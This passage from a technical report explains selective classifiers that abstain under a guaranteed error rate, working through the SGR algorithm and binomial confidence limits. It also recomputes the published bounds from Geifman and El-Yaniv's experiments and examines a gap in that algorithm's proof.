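# Selective classifiers with a guaranteed error rate, built on any confidence function

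## What is a selective classifier, and what exactly is guaranteed?

A selective classifier is a classifier that may decline to answer. It combines an ordinary classifier, which assigns a label to every input, with a selection rule, which decides for each input whether to release or withhold that label. The older name is classification with a reject option. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, give the example of a bank that uses a model to score loan applications. When the model declines, a human banker reviews the application, or a slower model that uses more expensive data takes over. The bank gets fewer automatic answers and, if the selection rule works well, fewer wrong ones.

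*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) describes a more recent case. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 read the text of 800 receipts and filled in 13,859 data fields, only 49% of them correctly. That is too many errors for the output to go straight into a company's books, so the system either accepts a field or sends it to a person for review. The aim is to accept as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among the accepted fields below a limit the user sets.

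### Coverage and selective risk

Write f for the classifier, x for an input and y for its true label. A confidence function κ gives each input a number, and a higher number means that f's answer deserves more trust. For a neural network the usual choice is the largest of the class scores in its final layer. The selection function g compares κ with a threshold θ:

g(x) = 1 (answer) if κ(x) ≥ θ, and g(x) = 0 (decline) if κ(x) < θ.

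Inputs and labels come from some unknown distribution. Coverage is the share of inputs that the selective classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

coverage(θ) = P(κ(X) ≥ θ)

R(θ) = P(f(X) ≠ Y and κ(X) ≥ θ) / coverage(θ)

Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs the classifier answers. If it answers 40% of all inputs and gives a wrong answer on 2% of all inputs, its selective risk is 2% / 40% = 5%. If it answers none, coverage is zero and selective risk is undefined.

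We can't compute these two quantities exactly because we don't know the distribution, but we can estimate them by counting examples in a sample. The ten invented examples below are sorted by confidence. Each row shows the result of setting θ to that row's κ, which accepts that row and every row above it.

| Example | κ | f's answer | Coverage | Errors among accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
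| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.91 | wrong | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.86 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

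With θ at 0.51, the classifier answers everything and gets three in ten wrong. Raising θ to 0.74 removes the three least confident answers, two of them wrong, and lowers the error rate to one in seven. At 0.94, the classifier makes no errors but gives only three answers, and four of the seven it withholds were right.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In this example, the risk is 30% at full coverage. As coverage decreases, the risk falls to 14% at 70% coverage, with a small bump on the way, then rises to 25% at 40% coverage and finally falls to zero. The rise comes from example 4, a confident mistake, which makes up a larger share of the remaining answers as correct answers with lower confidence are removed. Larger samples smooth the curve but may not remove such bumps. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of language models answering medical questions, points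 out that selective risk is not monotone in the threshold, so a stricter θ can increase the risk.

In practice, risk mostly falls as coverage falls. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six language models as content moderators. When Qwen2.5-32B answered only the half of the items it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, whereas OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the items it answered wrong at the same coverage. To compare risk-coverage curves, researchers often report the area under the curve (lower is better) or the risk at a fixed coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports both, with coverage fixed at 80% and 90%.

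### From a price on declining to a limit on errors

C. K. Chow analysed the reject option in 1957, for machines that read characters, and again in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's formulation puts a price on declining. Let an error cost 1 and a refusal cost ε. The total to minimise is then

P(wrong and accepted) + ε · P(declined),

and the best rule, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) set it out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, declines an input exactly when its probability of error exceeds ε. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper also solved the variant with a cap on the share of refusals. If the error probabilities are known exactly, the price doubles as a limit on errors: no accepted input has an error probability above ε, so the selective risk cannot exceed ε either. With estimated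 probabilities that assurance is gone. The price is also hard to name. What does it cost when an autopilot hands the wheel back to the driver?

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. They worked on noise-free problems, where some classifier in a known family labels every input correctly. For a finite family, they found that a learner never errs if it answers only where all classifiers that fit the training data agree. The share of inputs it declines shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. For linear classifiers, which form an infinite family, some distributions force any error-free learner to decline every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the noise-free assumption and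 let the user choose a target risk r* instead of requiring zero error. They took f and κ as given and searched only for a threshold, using an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR).

In theory, the choice of formulation matters little. Franc and colleagues proved that penalizing refusals, capping the risk and fixing the coverage all lead to the same kind of optimal rule, which answers when the input's error probability is below a cut-off and declines when it is above. In practice, the formulations differ in what the user must specify, and an error rate of 2% is easier to specify than the penalty for a refusal.

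### The guarantee and its two layers of chance

The user picks a target risk r* and a failure probability δ, and collects a calibration set of m labelled examples that played no part in training f or κ. Some procedure then chooses a threshold from those examples; call it θ̂. The guarantee is

P( R(θ̂) > r* ) ≤ δ,

where the probability runs over the draw of the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, state the same property for prediction rules in general, with α in place of r*.

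The calibration set and the future inputs are both drawn at random. To see the effect of the calibration draw, suppose that r* = 5% and δ = 1%, and that a thousand teams share the same f and κ but each collect their own m examples. Each team gets its own threshold, which has a fixed true selective risk that the team cannot see. The guarantee is that, on average, at most ten of the thousand teams deploy a threshold whose risk is above 5%. A team cannot tell from its calibration data whether its own threshold is one of these.

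A lucky team deploys a threshold whose true selective risk is 4%. It should expect eight mistakes in its next 200 accepted answers, but the count will vary. A binomial calculation shows that about 18 in 100 such batches will contain eleven or more mistakes, an error rate above 5%. These batches do not contradict the guarantee, because r* limits the long-run error rate, not the rate in any one batch.

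Selective risk is an average over everything the classifier accepts, so a particular answer can have less than a 95% chance of being right even when the guarantee holds. Suppose half of the accepted answers have a 1% chance of error and the other half a 9% chance. The selective risk is 5%, which meets the guarantee, but a user who receives an answer from the worse half faces nearly twice that risk. With a sensible κ, the answers just above the threshold will tend to be in the worse half.

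A limit on errors does not guarantee coverage. A classifier that declines every input stays within any such limit but is useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that some risk limits cannot be met for some distributions, in which case their procedure returns no rule.

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, states two conditions for the guarantee. The calibration examples and future inputs must be independent draws from one population, and the model, the scores and the list of candidate thresholds must all be fixed before anyone looks at a calibration label. The guarantee does not require f to be accurate, κ to be sensible or the data to follow any particular distribution, though a poor classifier reduces coverage.

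### Why a low calibration error is not enough

The obvious way to choose θ, lowering it for as long as the error rate on the calibration set stays within r*, does not guarantee that the error rate will stay within r* after deployment. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports simulations with this method in which the error rate exceeded a 5% target in 49% to 73% of trials. The method has two faults that need different fixes.

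One fault is the lack of a margin. Suppose we test only one threshold, chosen in advance, and its true selective risk is 6% against a target of 5%. If it accepts 100 of the calibration examples, it has a 44% chance of making five errors or fewer, and so passing. The problem is worse with small counts. In the table above, θ = 0.94 has no errors in three answers, but a threshold with a true risk of 30% would produce three correct answers about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

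The other fault is that whoever tunes θ tries many thresholds and keeps one with a low measured error rate. Each measured rate differs from the true rate by chance, so the search favours thresholds whose measured rates are low partly through luck, and that luck does not carry over to new inputs. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their accepted examples, so trying twenty gives fewer than twenty independent chances of a fluke, but still more than one.

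This effect is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates its size in a different setting, where a system tests changes to itself and keeps those that test well. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the test has normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation e. Averaged over all tests, the measurement is correct. But averaged over only the tests in which the change appears to be an improvement, and is therefore adopted, the measurement overstates the true effect by about 1.53e. Similarly, if a threshold is selected because its calibration error looked low, that error tends to understate its risk.

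To allow for sampling error, one replaces the measured error rate with an upper confidence limit, such as the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the exact limit for a count of errors in a known number of independent trials. To account for searching over several thresholds, one either makes the limits hold for all candidates at once or tests the candidates in an order set beforehand. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the user may then choose any threshold that passed, even using the same calibration data, because the guarantee already covers them all.

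### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The word "calibration" has two senses in machine learning that get confused. So far, "calibrate" has meant setting a threshold on held-out labelled data. Pugnana and colleagues use "coverage-calibration" in much the same way, although they set the threshold to reach a chosen coverage rather than a chosen error rate.

In the other sense, a model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In an example from *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022), 70% of the patients to whom a model assigns a lung cancer risk of 0.7 should go on to develop the disease. The paper's method declines inputs on which the stated probability is unreliable. Its aim is to make the remaining probabilities trustworthy, not to limit the error rate.

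The guarantee requires only that the threshold θ be set on held-out data. The confidence scores don't need to match the probability of being correct, and it helps little if they do. For example, if a classifier is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 on every input, its scores match frequencies perfectly but are useless for selection, because any threshold accepts all inputs or none. Conversely, if κ ranks inputs well, dividing all its values and θ by ten makes the scores badly wrong as probabilities, but the classifier still accepts exactly the same inputs.

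Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfident networks, can also improve calibration without improving the ranking. It divides a network's raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In *Safety-Flag*, this brought the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies but left the risk-coverage curves unchanged, because the items stayed in the same order. With three or more classes, the order can change slightly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports small gains from this, but emphasizes that better calibration does not guarantee a better ranking.

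This confusion appears in applied work. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026), which sorts microscopic algae into those a machine may label and those a taxonomist must see, proposes using SGR to find the threshold but adds that the threshold is trustworthy only if the scores match frequencies. SGR does not require this. Fitting a temperature to make the scores match can even do harm. If the same examples are also used to choose θ, then κ depends on the calibration labels, which violates one of the conditions of the guarantee.

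## How does SGR turn confidence scores into an error bound?

SGR takes a trained classifier f, a fixed confidence function κ, a target risk r*, a failure probability δ and a calibration set of m labelled examples. It returns a threshold θ and an upper bound b* on the selective risk at that threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv combined two older methods, using binary search to pick the thresholds to test and an exact confidence limit on an error rate to determine whether each one passes.

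### The search

The algorithm first sorts the calibration examples by κ, from the least confident (rank 1) to the most confident (rank m). If θ is set to the κ of the example at rank z, the classifier accepts that example and every example ranked above it, for a total of m − z + 1 if no two scores are equal. Only these m values of θ are worth considering, because a threshold between two neighbouring scores accepts the same calibration examples as the higher of the two.

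Testing all m thresholds would give luck m chances to let a bad one through. A binary search needs only k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ tests, which is 10 tests for 1,000 examples and 15 for 25,000. It keeps an interval of ranks, at first from z_min = 1 to z_max = m, and repeats the following steps k times:

1. Take the middle rank, z = ⌈(z_min + z_max)/2⌉, and set θ to the κ of the example at that rank.
2. Count the calibration examples with κ ≥ θ. Call this number n, and call the number of errors among them e.
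3. Compute B*, an upper confidence limit on the selective risk at θ, from n and e. The limit may fail with probability δ/k.
4. If B* is below r*, set z_max = z, so that the next test uses a lower threshold and accepts more examples. Otherwise set z_min = z, so that the next test accepts fewer.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the last θ it tested and sets b* to the B* from that test. It uses the confidence scores only to order the examples, and it counts errors using the labels.

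Step 3 divides the permitted failure probability by k to split it equally among the k limits. If each of ten limits has at most a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%.

### The exact limit for one threshold

B* is the value of b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer in n independent answers when each answer is wrong with probability b. That probability falls steadily as b rises, so the equation has exactly one solution whenever at least one accepted answer is right. If every accepted answer is wrong, B* is 1.

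The solution is the highest true error rate at which seeing so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ/k. Suppose 500 accepted answers contain 8 errors and δ/k is 0.005. If the true error rate were 3.68%, the probability of 8 or fewer errors would be 0.005. Any higher rate would make that probability smaller, so the limit is 3.68%, more than twice the measured rate of 1.6%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv credit this limit to a 1992 paper by O. Gascuel and G. Caraux. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls it the inversion of a binomial tail and connects it to Clopper and Pearson's 1934 confidence interval. SGR needs only the upper end of that interval. Software that prints a "95% Clopper–Pearson interval" usually allows a 2.5% failure probability on each side, so its upper end is the limit for a failure probability of 2.5%, not 5%.

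With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ/k, so B* = 1 − (δ/k)^(1/n). For 500 error-free answers at the same level, B* is 1.05%. When there are errors, the equation can be solved numerically by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the solution. This works because the left side falls as b rises. Statistics libraries can also compute B* directly as the 1 − δ/k quantile of a beta distribution with parameters e + 1 and n − e.

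Simpler formulas exist, but they cost a lot of coverage. One of the approximations that Langford lists, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, adds a fixed margin to the measured error rate:

e/n + √( ln(k/δ) / 2n ).

For 8 errors in 500, the formula gives a limit of 8.9%, while the exact limit is 3.7%. Even 1,000 accepted answers with no errors would get a limit of 5.1%, so a search with this formula could never certify a 5% target on a calibration set of 1,000. The limits are this loose because the formula allows for the largest possible sampling noise, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. A selective classifier usually operates where errors are rare and the noise is much smaller. A second approximation in Langford's list adapts to low error rates and gives 5.6% for 8 errors in 500.

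The textbook interval, the measured error rate plus or minus two standard errors, can be too narrow. Langford points out that its width is zero when a test set contains no errors, even though a finite sample can't prove that a classifier is perfect.

### Why the limit holds at a fixed threshold

Suppose we fix θ before seeing the calibration set. Each calibration example is then accepted if κ(x) ≥ θ and rejected otherwise, independently of the others. Given that n examples are accepted, they are independent draws from the part of the population that the classifier answers. The classifier is wrong on each with probability R(θ), the selective risk, so the error count e follows a binomial distribution with n trials and error probability R(θ).

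The limit fails when B* < R(θ). Because the left side of the equation falls as b rises, this happens exactly when the probability of e or fewer errors, computed at the true rate R(θ), is below δ/k. Let e₀ be the largest value of e that meets this condition. The limit then fails only if the sample contains e₀ or fewer errors, which has probability below δ/k by the definition of e₀. If the probability of zero errors is already at least δ/k, no such e₀ exists and the limit can't fail.

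This holds for every n. The overall chance of failure is an average of the chances for each n, so it is also below δ/k. When n is zero there is nothing to estimate, and setting B* to 1 ensures the bound still holds.

For a threshold whose selective risk is exactly 5%, with 500 accepted examples and δ/k = 0.005, the limit is below 5% if there are at most twelve errors and above 5% otherwise. Samples with at most twelve errors occur 0.26% of the time, about half as often as the 0.5% allowed. The rate falls short of 0.5% because errors come in whole numbers, and allowing thirteen would raise it to 0.55%. A rule that accepted any threshold with a measured error rate of at most 5% would accept this one about 55% of the time.

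The argument needs a threshold that does not depend on the calibration data. Geifman and El-Yaniv apply it to each of the k tests and add up the failure probabilities. This step is clearly correct when the k thresholds are fixed in advance, but less clearly correct when the search uses the calibration data to choose them.

### A worked search

Let m = 1,000, δ = 5% and r* = 5%. Then k = 10 and each test uses δ/k = 0.5%. The error counts below are invented, but the limits solve the equation exactly.

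| Test | Rank z | Accepted | Errors | Measured error | B* | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | 500 | 8 | 1.60% | 3.68% | accept more |
| 2 | 251 | 750 | 30 | 4.00% | 6.22% | accept fewer |
| 3 | 376 | 625 | 17 | 2.72% | 4.87% | accept more |
| 4 | 314 | 687 | 22 | 3.20% | 5.36% | accept fewer |

The first test covers the more confident half of the examples. Its limit is well below 5%, so the search lowers the threshold and tests the 750 most confident. Their measured error is still within the target, but the limit is not, so the search goes back to halfway between the two, at 625. That test passes, the fourth fails at 687, and the fifth passes at 656. The remaining tests narrow the search to a single rank.

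The plain rule would have accepted at least 750 examples, since 4% is below 5%. SGR accepts between 625 and 686, so the guarantee lowers coverage. Part of that reduction comes from the search, because the thresholds it tests share the 5% failure probability. If the fourth threshold had been the only one tested, with the whole 5% available, its limit would have been 4.5% and it would have passed.

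### The theorem covers b*, not r*

Geifman and El-Yaniv prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all k limits computed during the search, including the returned b*, are at least as high as the selective risks they bound. This guarantees the user's requested risk r* only if b* is no higher than r*.

The bound can come out far above the target if the confidence function ranks badly, as the SGR paper notes. Suppose f gets 20 of the 1,000 calibration examples wrong and κ ranks those 20 highest. Accepting all 1,000 would give a limit of 3.4%, which is within the 5% target. But the search starts with the upper half, which has all 20 errors in 500 answers and a limit of 6.8%. It therefore raises the threshold, which makes the error rate worse. It keeps raising the threshold after each failure until only the most confident example is left, which is wrong, and it returns b* = 100%. This bound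 is useless, though the theorem still holds because no error rate exceeds 100%.

The same example shows that the search can miss the threshold with the greatest coverage. *When should we trust the annotation* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) uses SGR to decide which matches between mass spectra and molecules a laboratory can accept without an expert. It describes SGR as choosing the threshold with the greatest coverage among all those that satisfy the bound. That is correct if the limit rises steadily as the threshold falls. If the limit goes up and down, as it may when the risk-coverage curve has bumps, a binary search can settle on one passing threshold without testing another that accepts more matches. The bound remains valid in that case, and only coverage is lost.

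A small calibration set can also make the target error rate impossible to guarantee. One reviewer of Geifman and El-Yaniv's paper calculated that with m = 500 and δ = 0.001, even a sample with no errors gives a bound of 1.8%, so SGR cannot guarantee a lower error rate, whatever the classifier.

The printed algorithm also has a smaller fault, which is that it returns the last threshold tested even if that threshold failed. With m = 1,000, the tenth test usually falls between a rank that has failed and a rank that has passed. If the tenth test fails, the algorithm returns the failing threshold, with b* slightly above r*, although it had already found a passing one right next to it. The code that Geifman and El-Yaniv released avoids this by running the loop once more. By then the interval has closed, so the extra round retests the passing rank and adds no new threshold to the count of k. Geifman's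 later slides, *Uncertainty and its Applications in Deep Neural Networks*, restate the goal as finding a θ with B* ≤ r*, which makes passing an explicit requirement.

Whichever version one uses, the remedy is to compare b* with r* before deploying anything, and to deploy nothing if b* is larger.

### The 2017 experiments

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on image classification. They trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network of the time, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they used VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, and measured both top-1 errors, where the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 errors, where the right label is not among its first five choices. SGR works with both because it only requires each answer to be marked right or wrong.

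The confidence function was the largest of the network's softmax scores, the class scores scaled to add up to one. The authors split each set of held-out images at random, using one half for calibration and the other to test the result. This gave about 5,000 images in each half for the CIFAR collections and about 25,000 for ImageNet. They set δ to 0.001 throughout. A selection of their results:

| Data and network | r* | Calibration error | Test error | Test coverage | Published b* |
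|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 78.6% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.54% | 4.86% | 96.0% | 4.91% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.19% | 1.87% | 21.3% | 1.97% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 9.27% | 9.38% | 59.5% | 9.98% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.62% | 4.74% | 48.8% | 5.00% |
| ImageNet top-5, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.81% | 1.79% | 53.5% | 2.00% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.81% | 1.89% | 59.4% | 2.00% |

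On CIFAR-10, the network had an error rate of 6.5% when it answered everything and under 1% when it declined about a fifth of the images. CIFAR-100 was harder, and the network answered only about a fifth of the images at a 2% error target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's headline result, which they also report in the abstract, was a top-5 error of 2% on ImageNet, guaranteed with probability 99.9%, at almost 60% coverage.

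The six tables contain 38 such rows, and in every one the test error is below both the target and the published bound. The bound in each row has its own 0.1% chance of failing. The authors did not correct for reporting several rows together because they considered δ very small and the rows few. A user who runs SGR for seven targets and picks one after seeing the results should allow for a failure probability of up to 0.7%.

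### Recomputing the published bounds

The tables give enough data to check b*. In the first CIFAR-10 row, a calibration coverage of 78.22% of 5,000 images means 3,911 accepted images, and an error rate of 0.79% means 31 errors among them. With m = 5,000, the search has k = 13 steps, so δ/k is 0.000077. The equation then gives B* = 1.48%, whereas the published bound is 0.99%.

Leaving out the division by k does not explain the difference, because the limit at the full δ of 0.001 is 1.34%, still well above the target. The table below gives the same calculation for four rows. The last column is the limit for a single threshold chosen in advance. The ImageNet counts are approximate because the paper gives the sample size only as about 25,000.

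| Row | Errors / accepted | Published b* | Exact limit at δ/k | Exact limit at δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, r* = 1% | 31 / 3,911 | 0.99% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, r* = 5% | 218 / 4,805 | 4.91% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100, r* = 2% | 12 / 1,005 | 1.97% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50, r* = 2% | 269 / 14,845 | 2.00% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

In all four rows, including the one behind the headline result, the exact limit exceeds the target, so a correct run of SGR would have rejected these thresholds and moved to higher ones. The exact limits are this report's own calculations from the paper's rounded figures, but rounding can't account for gaps this large.

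If the true selective risk in the first row were 0.99%, a calibration sample would contain 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, whereas the algorithm was supposed to allow only 0.0077%. For the headline ImageNet result, the corresponding probability is about 5%. If the threshold had been fixed beforehand, the counts would therefore support a 2% bound with roughly 95% confidence, rather than the stated 99.9%.

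To within rounding, each of the 38 published bounds also equals the measured error rate plus the gap between that rate and 100% divided by a power of two. In the first row, 0.79% + 99.21%/512 = 0.99%. A program that solves the equation by repeatedly halving the interval between the measured rate and 100% would produce such values if it always kept the lower half. In the first row, a correct program would move back up after going below 1.48%. A solver that stopped too early is therefore a plausible cause, though this is only an inference from the printed digits.

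Geifman and El-Yaniv's released code prints results in the layout of the paper's tables but does not reproduce the published numbers. It solves the equation by bisection, at δ/k, to a fine tolerance. For the counts in the first CIFAR-10 row, it gives about 1.5%, which agrees with the calculation above from the paper's formula but not with the published value.

The code has two minor faults of its own, and anyone who reuses it should fix them:

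- It recovers the number of errors by multiplying the error rate by the number accepted and cutting off the decimals. In ordinary computer arithmetic 1/49 × 49 comes out just below 1, so the code would count one error in 49 as none. The bound is then too low.
- It counts accepted examples by rank, whereas the deployed rule accepts everything with κ ≥ θ. If several examples tie at the threshold, the code may leave some of them out of the count although the classifier will answer inputs like them. Ties are a real possibility with softmax scores, because a very confident network can round many of them to exactly 1.

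An outside attempt to replicate the experiments suggests how much coverage is lost by using the correct bound. *NIPS Global Paper Implementation Challenge*, a repository written for a challenge of that name, used a CIFAR-10 network with 93.7% accuracy, almost the same as the original's. At a 1% target error rate, its test coverage was 70%, compared with 79% in the paper. At a 2% target, coverage was 14% compared with 21% on CIFAR-100, and 50% compared with 59% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet top-5. The repository's summary accordingly claims 60% coverage at a 3% error rate.

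The repository's bounds fit the equation in the rows that are easiest to check. For CIFAR-10 at a 5% target, 181 errors in 4,741 accepted images give a bound of 4.98%, which matches the printed value. The repository's tables contain misprints, including three CIFAR-100 bounds that are ten times too small. Its random data splits also differ from the original ones. Neither problem would explain a loss of nine or ten points of coverage on ImageNet, where the halves are large and the split matters little.

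All 38 test error rates could stay below their targets even if the bounds were wrong, because the thresholds still had some margin, though less than the stated confidence requires. A test error rate below the target also doesn't show that the true risk is below it. In the first CIFAR-10 row, the test half contained 36 errors in 3,928 accepted images, which on its own gives an exact upper limit of 1.49% on the selective risk at δ = 0.001. The test data are therefore compatible with a selective risk below 1% or well above it.

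Two reviewers of Geifman and El-Yaniv requested a comparison that would have exposed the problem. They asked how SGR differs from the plain rule of choosing the lowest threshold whose measured error is within the target, and one expected little overfitting with 5,000 examples. Even at that size, a correct calculation differs clearly from the plain rule, since on CIFAR-10 it requires a measured error rate of about half the 1% target. The plain rule's frequent failures in Zhou and Wang's simulations came from much smaller samples, of around 200.

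## Is the bound valid when the same data choose the threshold?

The exact bound behind SGR is valid for a threshold fixed before looking at the calibration set. SGR takes its thresholds from the calibration set, and the 2017 proof does not justify this step. This gap does not show that the guarantee is false. Several changes to the procedure avoid the problem, though most of them reduce coverage.

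### The gap in the proof

In their proof sketch, Geifman and El-Yaniv allow each step of the search a failure probability of δ/k, as if its threshold were known in advance. In SGR, the threshold depends on the data in two ways. Each θ is the confidence score of a calibration example, so the thresholds change with the sample. From the second step on, the rank tested also depends on which earlier tests passed, and therefore on the errors in the sample. With m = 1,000, step 1 always tests rank 501, but step 2 tests rank 251 after a pass and rank 751 after a failure. Step i can test any one of up to 2^(i−1) ranks, and across all possible outcomes the ten steps can test as many as 999 of the 1,000 ranks.

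For example, suppose the classifier errs on 3% of inputs in the most confident half of the population and on 9% in the next quarter, so the selective risk at 75% coverage is 5%. Let r* = 5% and δ/k = 0.5%, as in the worked search above. The first test accepts 500 examples and passes if they contain at most twelve errors, which happens in about 26% of calibration sets. Step 2 accepts 750 examples only in those sets. In those sets, the first 500 examples tend to have few errors by luck, and the second test counts them again. When step 2 accepts 750 examples, its limit falls below the true risk of 5% in about 1.3% of cases, more than twice the 0.5% that the proof sketch allows.

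This example doesn't disprove the theorem. In about 0.34% of all calibration sets (26% × 1.3%), the search leads to the 750 examples and then gives a false limit. The theorem concerns the total failure probability over all steps, which may well stay below δ because neighbouring thresholds share most of their examples and tend to fail together. But the sketch doesn't prove that. If we allow a failure probability of δ/k for every rank the search might land on, the sum for m = 5,000 and δ = 0.001 is 38% instead of 0.1%. The true probability is almost certainly far below 38%, but that is a guess.

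No published paper appears to point out this gap or close it. Jürgens and colleagues repeat the guarantee unchanged. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, describe SGR in passing as a binomial limit with the failure probability divided across the steps of a binary search. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) presents the guarantee as a theorem about a different algorithm, one that scans from high to low thresholds, and gives the bound as r* instead of the 2017 theorem's b*.

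*Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) searches for a threshold by applying single-threshold Clopper–Pearson bounds to every score in its calibration set, so it does not claim a finite-sample guarantee. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) gives a similar warning about its own calibration algorithm.

### What can be proved about the search

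The first of the two dependencies is almost harmless. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) proves that the limit holds at a rank fixed in advance, even though the threshold at that rank comes from the sample. For example, suppose the rank is 501 of 1,000 and the example there has confidence score t. If no scores are tied, then given only t, the 499 examples above it are independent draws from the inputs with κ > t, and the classifier is wrong on each with probability equal to the selective risk of accepting those inputs. The error count is therefore binomial for every value of t, so the limit holds.

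The proof leaves the example at the threshold out of both the count and the accepted set, whereas SGR includes it. According to Balaji, including it is valid if answers at the threshold are wrong at least as often as accepted answers overall. A sensible κ will usually satisfy this condition, but it isn't guaranteed to. Leaving out one example has very little effect on the bound.

The dependence on earlier tests is harder to deal with, but it can be partly fixed. Suppose the thresholds come from a list fixed in advance, and selective risk never increases as θ rises. Then every threshold below some cut-off is too risky and every one above it is safe. Before the search first passes a risky threshold, all the risky ones it tested must have failed. All the safe ones must have passed, because after a safe threshold fails, the search moves up, where every threshold is safe. Every earlier result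 was therefore correct, so the first risky threshold to pass must lie on the one path through the list where every result is correct. That path has at most k thresholds and does not depend on the data, so with k tests at δ/k, the chance of ever passing a risky threshold is at most δ.

This argument covers false passes, which are what a user worries about, but not the theorem's broader claim that all k limits hold. It also fails if the risk-coverage curve rises and falls. It does not apply directly to SGR's own thresholds, because with those the rank at which the risk crosses r* varies with the sample.

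### Correcting for every candidate

The simplest complete fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, N, rather than by the number of tests. The user can then search the candidates in any order and pick any threshold that passes.

For SGR, this means dividing δ by m instead of k and leaving out the example at the threshold. The search can stay as it is. In the worked search above, the first test had 8 errors in 500 answers and a limit of 3.68%. At δ/1,000 the limit becomes 5.03%, so the test narrowly fails.

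A correction over thousands of thresholds is wasteful because the tests at neighbouring thresholds are nearly the same. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) makes this objection and proposes instead a confidence band that covers all thresholds at once. The method simulates how the measured risks would fluctuate together, so highly correlated thresholds need a smaller correction than independent ones.

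Most users do better with a short list, or grid, of thresholds fixed in advance. The best threshold may fall between two grid points, but with about twenty points the loss is usually small. *ShiftGuard* compares 5 confidence functions, each with 21 thresholds and 3 sizes of calibration set. Any of these 315 combinations might be selected, so each is allowed a failure probability of 0.05/315, or about 0.016%. Its two risk targets do not double the number of combinations, because the same 315 limits are used for both.

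### Testing in a fixed order

Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the choice of a threshold as a problem of testing many hypotheses. In their framework, Learn then Test, each candidate θ has a null hypothesis that its selective risk is above r*. For a threshold that accepts n calibration examples with e errors, the p-value is the probability of so few errors if the risk were exactly r*:

p(θ) = Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · r*^j · (1 − r*)^(n − j).

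This is SGR's equation with r* in place of b. The p-value is at most δ′ exactly when the upper limit computed at level δ′ is at most r*. Rejecting the null hypothesis certifies the threshold. Any method that keeps the probability of at least one false rejection at or below δ gives a valid guarantee.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use a slightly different p-value for selective classification. They score each calibration example 1 if the classifier accepts it and is wrong, 0 if it accepts it and is right, and r* if it refuses. The expected score is at most r* exactly when the selective risk is at most r*. They can therefore test the risk, which is a ratio, by applying general bounds for averages to the mean score over all m examples.

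The Bonferroni correction is one way to control false rejections. Holm's method improves on it slightly by testing the smallest p-value at δ/N, the next smallest at δ/(N − 1) and so on, until one fails. Fixed-sequence testing can improve on Bonferroni much more. The user orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration set, tests them in that order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Every threshold that passed is certified.

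It may seem that using all of δ at every test should break the guarantee. The proof that it does not is short:

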